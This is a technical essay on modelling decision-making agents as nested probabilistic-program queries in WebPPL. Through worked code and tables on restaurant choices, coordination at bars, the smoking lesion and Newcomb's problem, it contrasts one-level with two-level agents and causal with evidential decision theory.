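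If the shift spread through the whole program, an observer who modelled Tom would also believe that the night was quiet, just because Tom would like it to be. The boundary of the agent's query prevents this. *social cognition*, a chapter of the textbook that introduced Sally, shows how with an example that has no agent. A machine makes widgets of various sizes, and a tester passes only those above some unknown tolerance. The chapter first writes the tester as a loop that draws widgets until one passes, then as an inner query with a condition, and treats the two as equivalent. A strict tester discards more widgets but always delivers one eventually.

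The observer in that example sees widgets of sizes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and infers the tolerance, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. With the inner query, the probability that the tolerance lies between 0.5 and 0.6 is 82%, because a lenient tester would probably have let through some smaller widgets. Moving the tester's condition into the outer query discards every run in which a widget fails. This removes more runs with strict testers, which exactly cancels the evidence for strictness, so the probability falls to one third.

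The same thing happens with Tom. Let *s* be the night, drawn in the observer's query, and let `tom(night)` be a one-level query that receives it. Write W(*s*, *a*) for the average of exp(alpha · U) on night *s* at restaurant *a*. Because `Infer` returns probabilities that add up to 1, the observer's program gives a night and an action the joint probability

P(*s*) · P(*a*) · W(*s*, *a*) / Z(*s*), where Z(*s*) = Σₐ P(*a*) · W(*s*, *a*)

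Summing this over actions gives P(*s*), so the night stays at even odds. Without the boundary, there is no division by Z(*s*), so each night's probability is proportional to P(*s*) · Z(*s*). Z(*s*) measures how well things tend to go for Tom on that night, so dividing by it keeps the belief from favoring nights that go well for him.

The observer can still learn from what Tom does. In this version Tom knows whether the night is quiet or busy, and he chooses Italian 63% of the time on quiet nights and 60% on busy ones. Seeing him choose Italian raises the probability of a quiet night from 50% to 51%. In the program without a boundary, the same observation would put it at 68%.

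The boundary between the queries also lets the program model an agent who fails. In another of the chapter's programs, Sally wants a cookie but presses the button that usually gives a bagel, and a bagel comes out. Sally's query conditions on getting a cookie, and the observer's query conditions on the bagel. No run could meet both conditions if they applied to the same draw of the food. Because the queries are separate, the observer can infer that Sally probably doesn't know how the machine works. If the prior probability that she knows is one half, the posterior probability is one sixth.

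A boundary around the agent's query protects only the variables outside it, so Tom's own query still uses the distorted meals. The two-level agent solves this by putting a second boundary around the world model. The expectation query contains no factor, so it simulates nights and meals at their ordinary probabilities. The factor sits outside that query and applies only to the average it returns.

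This works only for variables that the programmer draws inside the expectation query. Suppose the agent's query draws the night along with the action, and the expectation query averages only over meals. The program appears to have two levels, but its factor again weights the results toward quiet nights, giving them a probability of 88%. The agent then chooses French 79% of the time instead of 89%.

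### Treating the future as already observed

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that programs of this kind condition on a future event as if it were a present observation. They take their example from the coordination game in Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2014 paper, which Evans and colleagues also used. Alice and Bob want to meet but can't contact each other. There are two bars, and each of them normally goes to the first one 55% of the time. The program draws Alice's bar from her usual habits, draws Bob's from his, and conditions on the two being the same. The probability that Alice goes to the first bar becomes

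0.55 × 0.55 / (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) ≈ 0.60

Tolpin and Dobkin object that if Alice wants to meet Bob and knows that he prefers the first bar, however slightly, she should always go there. Her chance of meeting him would then be 55%. If she follows the program while Bob keeps to his habits, her chance is 51%, only slightly above the 50.5% she would get without thinking about him. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's agents do better as they reason more deeply about each other, because each further level multiplies their odds of choosing the first bar by 11/9. But an agent that maximised expected utility would need only one level of reasoning to choose that bar every time.

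They identify two mistakes in the program. It treats Alice as if she knew in each case where Bob was. It also expresses her two preferences differently, with her taste in bars as a probability and her wish to meet Bob as an absolute requirement.

In their second example, Alice instead wants to avoid Bob. She gets 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she doesn't, and has no preference between the bars. Bob still goes to the first bar 55% of the time, so Alice's best policy is always to go to the second, for an expected reward of 0.55. If the program conditions on a single sampled location for Bob, however, it sends Alice to whichever bar he isn't in. She then goes to the second bar 55% of the time and appears to earn 1 every time. But she can't see where he is going, so mixing the bars in those proportions would earn her about 0.505 on average.

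Tolpin and Dobkin aim this example at *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018), in which a chaser looks for a runner on a map of Bremen and each plans by simulating the other. The chaser's program weights a planned route by exp(alpha × the time the runner is visible), and it can average this weight over many simulated runners. Seaman and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from exponentiating the average reward. Simulating more runners therefore makes the estimate of the one-level formula more accurate, but doesn't turn it into the two-level formula.

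Seaman and colleagues' agents still behaved sensibly in many ways. Against an evasive runner, a chaser who expected evasion succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, while one who expected a naive runner succeeded in 18. This shows that a better model of the opponent helps, but it doesn't answer Tolpin and Dobkin, because the study did not compare its chaser with one that scored expected reward.

Tolpin and Dobkin say that conditioning on the future is related to Newcomb's problem, but they don't work out the connection. The bar example suggests one way to do so. Alice and Bob choose independently, but the condition keeps only runs in which they choose the same bar. Within those runs, Bob's choice matches Alice's as reliably as a perfect predictor's guess would. Conditioning on something that depends on both choices creates this correlation, as in the Evidential Blackmail problem.

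The one-level program makes this mistake because it conditions on the result and infers the action. An evidential agent instead conditions on its action and averages over the possible outcomes, including those where it misses Bob. It would go to the first bar every time, as would a causal agent, so the mistake isn't specifically evidential.

The bar examples are also less damaging than the restaurants, where the program ranks Tom's options wrongly. Meeting Bob is a yes-or-no goal, so once we divide out Alice's habits, the program ranks the first bar above the second, as both theories do, but it doesn't reliably choose the first.

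### How the action prior can outweigh success

Alice's habits affect the calculation through the action prior, which multiplies the weight of each action in both formulas. Abram Demski gives an example where this leads to an absurd choice. Someone needs $200 for rent and has $25. Gambling the money gives a 1 in 16 chance of reaching $200. The person also knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, so entering them would certainly work. But if the program draws actions at random, it has only a one in a million chance of entering those numbers.

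Suppose the prior probability of the gamble is one half. Out of 32 million runs, the program gambles in 16 million and succeeds in one million of those. It enters the right lottery numbers in only 32 runs, and succeeds in all of them. Conditioning on success therefore makes the gamble 31,250 times as likely as the winning ticket, because the program so rarely samples the winning numbers from its prior.

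The result depends on what the programmer counts as one action. If "enter the winning numbers" were one of two options in a `uniformDraw`, the odds would be 16 to 1 in favor of the lottery. Its prior was low only because the program drew each digit of the ticket separately at random.

A lopsided prior can be deliberate. In a vending machine example from *social cognition*, Sally can press a button once, twice or three times, with prior probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The prior represents effort, and an observer who sees her press twice can infer that one press probably wouldn't have worked. We can rewrite any action prior as a utility because the two-level weight equals exp(alpha · E[U | *a*] + log P(*a*)). At alpha = 1, the prior penalizes pressing twice rather than once by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25 units of utility. The person with the lottery numbers would not attach such a penalty to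 the ticket, so the prior misrepresents what they want in that case.

We can fix this by conditioning repeatedly, using the output of one query as the action prior of the next. Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of success rates, so the gamble's odds against the lottery fall by a factor of 16. After five rounds the lottery is favored by about 2 to 1, and after six by 34 to 1. With enough rounds, the action most likely to succeed always becomes the most probable, as long as its prior probability wasn't zero.

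Scoring expected utility doesn't repair the prior by itself. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the two-level agent still prefers the gamble until alpha reaches about 14. If we replace the condition with a one-level factor, the agent prefers the gamble at every alpha, because the one-level weights approach the odds of 31,250 to 1 as alpha grows.

For graded utilities, repeating the one-level query makes the problem worse. Tom's odds of choosing Italian are multiplied by 838/512 each round, and after five rounds he chooses it 92% of the time. Repetition strengthens the score's existing ranking, so it removes the influence of the prior but not the bias toward gambles.

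Using more rounds does help if we weaken each one to compensate. With *n* rounds at alpha/*n* each, an action's weight is P(*a*) · E[exp(alpha · U/*n*) | *a*]ⁿ. A single query gives the same weight if it simulates *n* independent meals for each candidate action and factors on their average utility. The table shows the results for Tom at alpha = 1.

| Meals averaged per run | Probability of choosing French |
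|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% |
| 2 | 45.1% |
| 3 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 71.8% |
| 100 | 87.5% |
| Exact expectation | 89.1% |

The one-level and two-level agents are therefore the two ends of a range. Three meals are enough to put French first, but no finite number of meals gives exactly the two-level probabilities.

In a comment thread under Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a forum post on a different subject, one participant described the one-level agent's fault as wishful thinking and proposed a way to get the exact formula without an expectation query. The program draws *n* at random from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, simulates *n* outcomes, and multiplies the run's weight by each outcome's utility, which must not be negative. If *m* is the expected utility of an action, its average weight is

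Σₙ (*e*⁻¹/*n*!) · *m*ⁿ = *e*^(*m* − 1)

This is proportional to *e*ᵐ, as in the two-level formula at alpha = 1. The method is exact in theory, but sampling from it can be impractical. Adding 10 to Tom's utilities makes them non-negative, but then most of the weight is on runs with around 15 meals, and a Poisson draw with mean 1 equals 15 about three times in ten trillion.

### Does modelling human error excuse the gambles?

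Evans and colleagues aim to model human mistakes, which is a good reply to the complaint that Tom sometimes eats at the worse restaurant. This aim also answers part of Tolpin and Dobkin's objection about the bars, because in a model of a real Alice, she need not go to the first bar every time.

The fact that people make mistakes doesn't justify the one-level formula. The one-level agent still prefers Italian at high alpha, where the two-level agent's mistakes disappear, so its preference is a consistent taste for risk. A later chapter of the same book says that softmax noise represents random errors but fits systematic ones badly, such as those of Fred, who smokes every day while trying to quit. Some people do chase long shots, and a programmer may want to model them. But an observer who uses a one-level agent to infer preferences assumes that everyone has this trait. If Tom chooses the Italian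 restaurant, the observer will underestimate how much he likes average Italian meals, because it will attribute part of his choice to a taste for risk.

Tolpin and Dobkin reject describing varied choices as errors. In their example, someone who eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest may simply like variety, rather than be failing to eat eggs every day. They propose stating every preference as a probability. Alice's wish to meet Bob becomes the probability that she would choose his bar if she knew where he was going and had no other preference.

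They then condition on the distribution of Bob's location instead of one sampled location. This averages the logarithm of a probability over the places Bob might be, then exponentiates the average. They show that Alice's choices then follow a softmax rule with expected rewards, so their remedy has the same mathematical form as the two-level agent, although they interpret the randomness differently. If each person would choose to join the other with probability 0.9, one level of reasoning again gives Alice a probability of about 0.60 of choosing the first bar. With unlimited levels, that probability settles near 0.85, whereas under the hard condition it would approach 1.

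### Changing the action without changing the world

Researchers on planning arrived at something close to the two-level rule from another direction, by asking what an inference optimises.

Let *p* be the distribution over runs before weighting and *q* any other distribution over the same runs. A query with a factor returns the *q* that maximises

alpha · E_q[U] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* departs from *p*, so the query trades higher utility against distance from the original program. It can raise utility by making either good actions or good luck more probable, and the formula penalizes both changes in the same way. For an Italian meal, the one-level agent raises expected utility from 3.2 to 7.4 by changing the chances of each kind of meal, with a penalty of only 0.7.

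Tom can choose where he eats but not how well the chef cooks. If *q* must keep the world model's probabilities for the meal given the restaurant, only the action probabilities can change. The best *q* then gives each action a probability proportional to P(*a*) · exp(alpha · E[U | *a*]), which is the two-level rule. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) reports that Levine used this restriction in 2018 for agents that act repeatedly and value some randomness in their own behaviour.

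Researchers who describe planning as inference mean different things by it. Some compute the probabilities of actions given success, as Tom's query does. Others look for the single most probable run, or for the action sequence with the best total over all outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write each of these as an optimisation like the one above and show that they differ only in how they weight entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Planning needs its own weighting, which matches none of the standard types when the world is random. This weighting drops the credit that ordinary inference gives for spreading probability over actions.

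The distinction matters much less when the world is deterministic, because there are no chance outcomes to be optimistic about and the most probable successful run contains a best plan. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 small random decision problems. Their approximate planning algorithm made better choices than the exact standard methods when outcomes were highly random, but two of the standard methods did better when outcomes were nearly certain. On six sets of planning competition problems, their algorithm clearly outperformed the strongest rival in the two sets with substantial randomness.

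However, planning inference doesn't automatically stop Tom from gambling. The paper's objective has a risk parameter λ, which plays the same role as alpha. For any λ above zero, the objective ranks policies by E[exp(λ · R)], where R is total reward. At λ = 1, Tom would go to the Italian restaurant every time. The method maximises expected reward, which favours the French restaurant, only as λ approaches zero.

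Later papers apply the correction to active inference, a theory in which agents act both to reach preferred states and to gain information. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites the planning objective as an extra entropy term in a quantity that the agent minimises. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call the underlying fault optimistic inference, in which conditioning on a goal favours futures where chance events bring it about. They explain that the correction reflects the fact that an agent can't control the noise in its environment.

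In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) combine the planning correction with terms that reward gathering information. In three grid-world environments, the full method outperformed versions that left out either part. They also state that the planning correction alone makes the objective equivalent to maximising expected reward. For Tom, that holds only if the optimisation leaves the meal probabilities fixed. If we add the entropy term but still let *q* change those probabilities, the optimisation scores each restaurant by the logarithm of E[exp(U) | *a*], which is 6.7 for Italian and 6.2 for French, so Tom again chooses the Italian restaurant.

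## What happens when a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can then rank the actions in opposite orders, and the program's ranking depends on how it models the source of the action. Tom's restaurant program passes the candidate action to the world model as an argument. A program built that way ignores the hidden cause's influence on the action, so it ranks actions as CDT does. To make it rank them as EDT does, the programmer can add a self-model, which is code that generates the agent's action from its causes. The program must also keep only the runs where this action matches the candidate.

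### A lesion that makes people smoke

In the 1950s, the public learned that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies responded by suggesting that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but the companies' story is a clean test of the two theories because, in it, smoking indicates cancer without causing it.

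Many philosophers tell the story with a lesion instead of a gene. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that having it costs 10 units of utility. People with the lesion smoke at a rate of 0.8 and everyone else at a rate of 0.2. Smoking is worth 1 to anyone who does it. Out of 100 people, we would expect these numbers, with each group's utility in brackets:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
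| Lesion | 40 people (−9) | 10 people (−10) |
| No lesion | 10 people (1) | 40 people (0) |

In each row, smokers are better off by 1. Smoking can't give anyone the lesion, so CDT recommends smoking. But 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20% of abstainers, so learning that you will smoke would be bad news, and EDT recommends abstaining. The textbook uses the same four utilities and two percentages.

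The programs below share two functions. One gives the utility of a situation, and the other is the self-model:

```
var utility = function(lesion, smoke) {
  return (lesion ? -10 : 0) + (smoke ? 1 : 0);
};

var smokes = function(lesion) {
  return flip(lesion ? 0.8 : 0.2);
};
```

### Passing the action as an argument

The first agent has the same two-level structure as the restaurant agent in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*. Alpha is 1, so the code leaves it out.

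```
var argumentAgent = function() {
  return Infer({model() {
    var candidate = flip(0.5);   // true means smoke
    var eu = expectation(Infer({model() {
      var lesion = flip(0.5);
      return utility(lesion, candidate);
    }}));
    factor(eu);
    return candidate;
  }});
};
```

The expectation query draws the lesion with a fair coin whichever action the agent is considering, so the probability of a lesion stays at 0.5. The expected utilities are

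- Smoking: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- Abstaining: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The agent smokes with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. This is the causal ranking, and the function `smokes` plays no part in it.

*Patterns of inference*, a chapter in the older Church edition of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, treats interventions the same way. To model deliberately giving a patient a cold, the chapter defines `cold` as true instead of conditioning on it in a query.

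### Adding a self-model

To build the second agent, `selfModelAgent`, we keep everything in the first and add two lines to the expectation query:

```
var lesion = flip(0.5);
var action = smokes(lesion);
condition(action === candidate);
return utility(lesion, candidate);
```

Now the simulated world contains the agent's own action, which depends on the lesion. When the agent considers smoking, `condition` discards the runs in which the simulated action is abstaining. Of 100 runs, 50 remain, and the lesion is present in 40 of them. When the agent considers abstaining, it is present in only 10 of the remaining 50. The values become

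- Smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The agent smokes with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁵), or 0.7%. Adding a self-model and one condition switched it from the causal ranking to the evidential one. The utilities, the action prior, the lesion's prior probability and the two-level structure are the same as before.

The change can be even smaller in practice. The documentation page WebPPL's *Conditioning* describes an operator called `observe` as shorthand for drawing a value from a distribution and conditioning on what it is. With `observe`, the two added lines become one:

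```
observe(Bernoulli({p: lesion ? 0.8 : 0.2}), candidate);
```

A reader who skims the program could easily take this for a routine piece of statistics about smokers.

Neither the self-model nor the condition changes the ranking by itself. If we keep the self-model but delete the condition, the program simulates an action but never uses it, so the values go back to −4 and −5. If we keep the condition but draw the simulated action with `flip(0.5)`, the action is an independent draw like Tom's, and the values are again −4 and −5.

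A programmer could also delete the condition and score the simulated `action` instead of `candidate`. Both candidates are then worth −4.5, so the agent chooses at random. The condition connects the action the agent is considering to the action in its model of the world.

### Drawing the action from the self-model

The third agent has one level. Its self-model supplies the action directly, and the program scores each simulated run:

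```
var oneLevelAgent = function() {
  return Infer({model() {
    var lesion = flip(0.5);
    var action = smokes(lesion);
    factor(utility(lesion, action));
    return action;
  }});
};
```

This is a natural way to write the problem. It tells the story in causal order, from the lesion to the action to the result, and then asks which action goes with good results. There are four kinds of run:

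| | Probability | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 0.4 | *e*⁻⁹ | 0.00005 |
| Lesion, abstains | 0.1 | *e*⁻¹⁰ | 0.000005 |
| No lesion, smokes | 0.1 | *e*¹ | 0.272 |
| No lesion, abstains | 0.4 | *e*⁰ | 0.400 |

The agent smokes with probability 0.272/0.672, or about 40%. Half of the population smokes, so the weighting has made smoking less likely than under the prior. By that measure, the agent ranks abstaining above smoking, as EDT does.

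The nested-inference agent leans toward abstaining because healthy runs receive nearly all the weight, and most healthy people abstain. Its result differs from the evidential agent's 0.7% because runs with the lesion, like Tom's bad meals, get a multiplier so close to zero that a worse lesion would hardly change the result.

Two modest factors remain. Health is four times as probable given abstaining as given smoking, which multiplies the odds of abstaining by 4. The pleasure of smoking multiplies the odds of smoking by *e*, about 2.7. If smoking were worth 2, its factor would be 7.4, and the agent would smoke 65% of the time. EDT would still recommend abstaining, because smoking would have to be worth more than 6 to outweigh the lower probability of health that it indicates.

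The agent's ranking also depends on alpha. The table gives the probability that each agent smokes.

| Alpha | `argumentAgent` | `selfModelAgent` | `oneLevelAgent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 18.2% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | under 0.001% | 83.4% |

At low alpha, the one-level agent behaves much like the evidential agent, because the exponential is nearly linear for small numbers and so the average score follows expected utility. At high alpha, the best possible run dominates, and in that run the agent smokes and is healthy. The agent then smokes most of the time, as the causal agent does, but for a different reason. The causal agent gives the lesion a probability of 0.5 and recognizes that smoking won't change it, whereas the one-level agent behaves as if it didn't have the lesion, which has a probability of about 1 in 12,000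 in its weighted runs at alpha = 1.

The one-level agent departs from the causal answer because its action depends on the lesion. If it drew its action with `flip(0.5)`, independently of the state as in *social cognition*, it would smoke 73% of the time, like `argumentAgent`, because smoking adds 1 to utility with or without the lesion. Scoring sampled utility therefore doesn't cause the departure by itself, but it does make the agent fall short of the evidential answer.

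The one-level agent also inherits its action prior from the self-model. In this example half of people smoke, so the prior favours neither action. Suppose instead that 90% of people smoke, while 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers still have the lesion. The evidential values remain −7 and −2, and smoking still has a causal advantage of 1, so the two-level agents smoke as often as before. But the one-level agent's odds of smoking rise by a factor of 9, and it smokes 86% of the time. If only 10% of people smoked, it would smoke 7% of the time. It imitates the majority, even though the popularity of smoking doesn't affect the choice under either theory.

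`selfModelAgent` avoids this because it draws the simulated action and the candidate action separately. The self-model generates the simulated action inside the expectation query, where conditioning divides out the base rate, while a fair coin in the agent's query generates the candidate. If we moved the lesion, the simulated action and the condition up into the agent's query, the division would no longer happen separately for each candidate, and the agent would smoke 40% of the time, like `oneLevelAgent`.

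A version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that renaming the variables turns one problem into the other, and they credit the idea to Gibbard and Harper. The lesion becomes a disposition to take both boxes, and the cancer becomes the empty box. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's disposition perfectly, half of people are disposed to one-box, and people act on their disposition 90% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, argument passing gives the causal result we computed there, a self-model gives the evidential one, and the one-level agent falls in between, one-boxing 77% of the time.

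### When the agent knows the cause

So far, no agent has known whether it has the lesion. We can tell the agent by drawing the lesion outside its query and passing in the value:

```
Infer({model() {
  var lesion = flip(0.5);
  return sample(selfModelAgent(lesion));
}});
```

The agent no longer draws the lesion itself, but it keeps its self-model and condition. If it has the lesion, every run in its expectation query includes the lesion. The condition discards 20% of those runs when the agent considers smoking and 80% when it considers abstaining, but the remaining runs all include the lesion, so its probability stays at 1. With the lesion, smoking is worth −9 and abstaining −10, and without it they are worth 1 and 0. The agent smokes 73% of the time in both cases, as `argumentAgent` does.

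The general argument resembles the one for independent draws. Let *z* stand for all the direct causes of the action in the model and *s* for any background variable that the action doesn't affect. Once *z* is known, the action depends on nothing else, so

P(*s* | *a*, *z*) = P(*s* | *z*) · P(*a* | *z*) / P(*a* | *z*) = P(*s* | *z*)

Intervening on the action also leaves P(*s* | *z*) unchanged, so each outcome has the same probability whether we condition on the action or intervene on it. The earlier exceptions still apply for further conditions that depend on the action and the state, and for actions with zero probability given *z*.

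Paul Christiano uses this result to defend EDT. He argues that an evidential agent should condition on everything it knows, including the inputs to its own decision. If it knows all those inputs, its action gives it no further evidence about anything upstream, and EDT recommends what CDT recommends. The agent can then leave everything upstream of the action out of its model. This saves a lot of work, because that part contains the agent's whole decision process, which is too large for it to reason about explicitly. On this view, argument passing is a convenient shortcut for an evidential agent.

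The shortcut depends on the agent knowing its inputs, and Christiano concedes that limited introspection may make it hard to condition on all of them. When the lesion is hidden, argument passing gives −4 and −5, while conditioning gives −7 and −2. An evidential agent would therefore have no reason to treat the argument-passing values as approximations of the conditional ones.

One form of CDT looks much like this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes Brian Skyrms's version, which lists the possible settings of everything the agent can't influence, finds the action's conditional expected utility within each setting, and averages the results using the settings' unconditional probabilities. For smoking, the two settings give −9 and 1, and the average is −4. We could get the same number by running the evidential expectation query once with the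 lesion and once without it, and averaging the results in the same way. The causal and evidential agents therefore agree about the value of smoking in each case but disagree about whether considering smoking should make the case with the lesion more probable.

Knowing whether it has the lesion affects the one-level agent differently. It smokes 92% of the time if it knows it has the lesion and 40% if it knows it doesn't. Dividing by the prior shows that it now favours smoking by a factor of *e* in both cases, which is the correct ranking under both theories, but how often it smokes still follows the base rates. It behaves almost the same when it knows it is healthy as when it doesn't know, because without that knowledge it already acted as if it were healthy.

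An observer who sees either two-level agent smoke learns nothing about whether it has the lesion, because those agents smoke equally often with and without it. Seeing the informed one-level agent smoke raises the observer's probability of a lesion from 50% to 69%.

### The tickle defence

People rarely know whether they have a lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that they don't need to, because a lesion that makes people smoke would presumably do so by making them want to. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable feeling it assumes.

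We can test it by giving the self-model an intermediate step:

```
var lesion = flip(0.5);
var craving = flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.1);
var action = flip(craving ? 0.875 : 0.125);
```

These numbers reproduce the original smoking rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the agent conditions its expectation query on whether it feels a craving. With a craving, the probability of a lesion rises to 0.9 whichever action the agent considers, so smoking is worth −8 and abstaining −9. Without one, the probability is 0.1, and the values are 0 and −1. Either way, the evidential agent now smokes 73% of the time, even though it still doesn't know whether it has the lesion.

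Even good evidence about the lesion may not lead EDT to recommend smoking if it leaves out the cause of the action. Suppose that, instead of noticing a craving, the agent takes a blood test that makes it 95% sure it has the lesion. In the original self-model, considering smoking raises that to 98.7%, and considering abstaining lowers it to 82.6%. Smoking is then worth −8.87 and abstaining −8.26, so EDT still recommends abstaining. It would recommend smoking only if the test made the agent at least about 97% sure that it had the lesion, or that it didn't. Noticing the craving makes the agent only 90% sure it has the lesion, but EDT then recommends smoking. This is because the action depends on the lesion only through the craving, so once the agent knows about the craving, its choice gives no more evidence about the lesion.

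Ellery Eells developed a more general version of the defence. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that a tickle is a reliable signal of the hidden state, and that an agent may not have one. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute called a metatickle, which is a fact about its own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act best. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore knows everything through which the lesion can affect its choice.

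The one-craving program satisfies this assumption because we wrote it that way. It is less clear that a realistic agent would. Huttegger, for instance, asks whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent starts with or those it reaches by deliberating. Richard Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so those should screen off the evidence.

### Agents who don't know why they act

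The main objection to the tickle defence is that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to David Lewis and John Pollock, among others. A decision theory should give good advice to those agents too, and the defence doesn't show that EDT does. In the program, they correspond to the original `selfModelAgent`, which can't observe the lesion and gives up a unit of utility only to avoid evidence of it.

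Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion example is unfair to EDT, although they reject EDT on other grounds. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion couldn't be correlated. For the agent's beliefs to be accurate, it would have to live among people who decide differently than it does and not know that they do. They find the problem so confused that they recommend philosophers abandon it.

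Their complaint applies to the self-model. According to `smokes`, the agent smokes 80% of the time if it has the lesion and 20% if it doesn't. It actually smokes 0.7% of the time in both cases, because the code that makes its choice doesn't include the lesion. If we correct the self-model by setting both rates to 0.7%, smoking is no longer evidence of a lesion, the values of smoking and not smoking become −4 and −5, and the agent smokes 73% of the time. Setting both rates to 73% doesn't change this result. An evidential agent with an accurate self-model therefore reaches the causal answer here, because that self-model contains no correlation between its choice and the lesion.

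The lesion might instead change how much the agent enjoys smoking, which would make its effect part of the agent's code. For example, agents like `argumentAgent` would smoke at a rate of 0.8 if they had the lesion and it made smoking worth 1.39 to them, and at a rate of 0.2 if they lacked it and smoking was worth −1.39. The agent's code uses this value to compute utility, so if its self-model could also access the value, the agent could work out whether it had the lesion. For this reason, Eells objected that the standard problem requires people to be uncertain about their own desires, which seems unrealistic.

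Complete knowledge of one's beliefs and desires may not remove the correlation between an act and something it doesn't cause. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. He takes an example from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners reason alike, and each might choose one thing and do the other. Their slips are correlated, but neither causes the other. Because the slips don't come from the prisoners' beliefs, desires or deliberation, knowing all of those doesn't remove the correlation between their acts.

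Slips have the same effect in the medical example. Suppose the agent's choice is independent of the lesion, and that it chooses to smoke half the time. If it has the lesion and chooses to abstain, it smokes anyway 20% of the time. If it doesn't have the lesion and chooses to smoke, it abstains anyway 20% of the time. Otherwise it does what it chose. The smoking rate is then 0.6 with the lesion and 0.4 without, so 60% of smokers have the lesion. Conditioning on the act gives smoking a value of −5 and abstaining −4, so the evidential agent again usually chooses to abstain, with a 27% chance of choosing to smoke.

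An accurate self-model doesn't solve this version of the problem. If we repeatedly set the self-model's rate of choosing to smoke to the agent's own output and leave the slips in place, the agent settles at choosing to smoke only about 2% of the time. The correlation persists because the lesion actually influences what the agent does.

In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defended EDT without Eells's earlier assumption about how common causes work. According to Armendt, they argue that an agent should believe the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome, and that standards of rational choice don't properly apply to the extent that an outside factor pushes the act into line with the hidden state. Armendt replies that these standards apply unless the act is inevitable. The reply seems right in this example, because even an agent with the lesion abstains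 80% of the time if it chooses to, so its deliberation clearly matters.

The programmer can restore the causal ranking by conditioning on the choice instead of the act. The choice is independent of the lesion, so choosing to smoke is worth −4.1 and choosing to abstain −4.9, allowing for slips. The agent then chooses to smoke 69% of the time. Conditioning on the choice treats it as the agent's real option and the slip as part of the world. This works only if the lesion can't influence the choice in some other way the agent doesn't know about.

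Huttegger reaches a similar limit by modelling an agent that, as it deliberates, keeps updating on how likely it is to choose each action. In his models, EDT and CDT agree more often than philosophers had thought. They conflict only when the agent expects that it might fail to carry out its choice, for example by choosing not to smoke and then smoking anyway.

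## What happens when a prediction is drawn from the action or forced to match it?

The two-level agent takes one box more than 99% of the time when the code draws the prediction from the candidate action, but takes both boxes 73% of the time when the code draws the prediction separately. Both programs pass the action to the world model as an argument, so argument passing alone doesn't make an agent causal. The result also depends on which lines of the world model use that argument. A constraint that forces the prediction to match the action can lead the agent to take one box or both, depending on which query contains the constraint.

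### One agent, several predictors

The programs below keep the earlier payoffs of 10 and 1 and the 90% accurate predictor, with alpha at 1.

```
var choices = ['one-box', 'two-box'];

var payoff = function(choice, forecast) {
  return (forecast === 'one-box' ? 10 : 0) +
         (choice === 'two-box' ? 1 : 0);
};

var noisyCopy = function(choice) {
  var other = choice === 'one-box' ? 'two-box' : 'one-box';
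  return flip(0.9) ? choice : other;
};

var agent = function(predict) {
  return Infer({model() {
    var candidate = uniformDraw(choices);
    var eu = expectation(Infer({model() {
      return payoff(candidate, predict(candidate));
    }}));
    factor(eu);
    return candidate;
  }});
};
```

This is the two-level agent with a slot for the predictor. Here are two functions that could fill the slot:

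```
var separate = function(candidate) { return uniformDraw(choices); };
var copied = function(candidate) { return noisyCopy(candidate); };
```

The function `separate` ignores the candidate action and forecasts each choice half the time. One-boxing is then worth 5 and two-boxing 6, so the agent two-boxes 73% of the time. With `copied`, the forecast matches the candidate action 90% of the time. One-boxing is then worth 9 and two-boxing 2, so the agent one-boxes 99.9% of the time. The values under `separate` are the causal ones from the hand calculation, and those under `copied` are the evidential ones.

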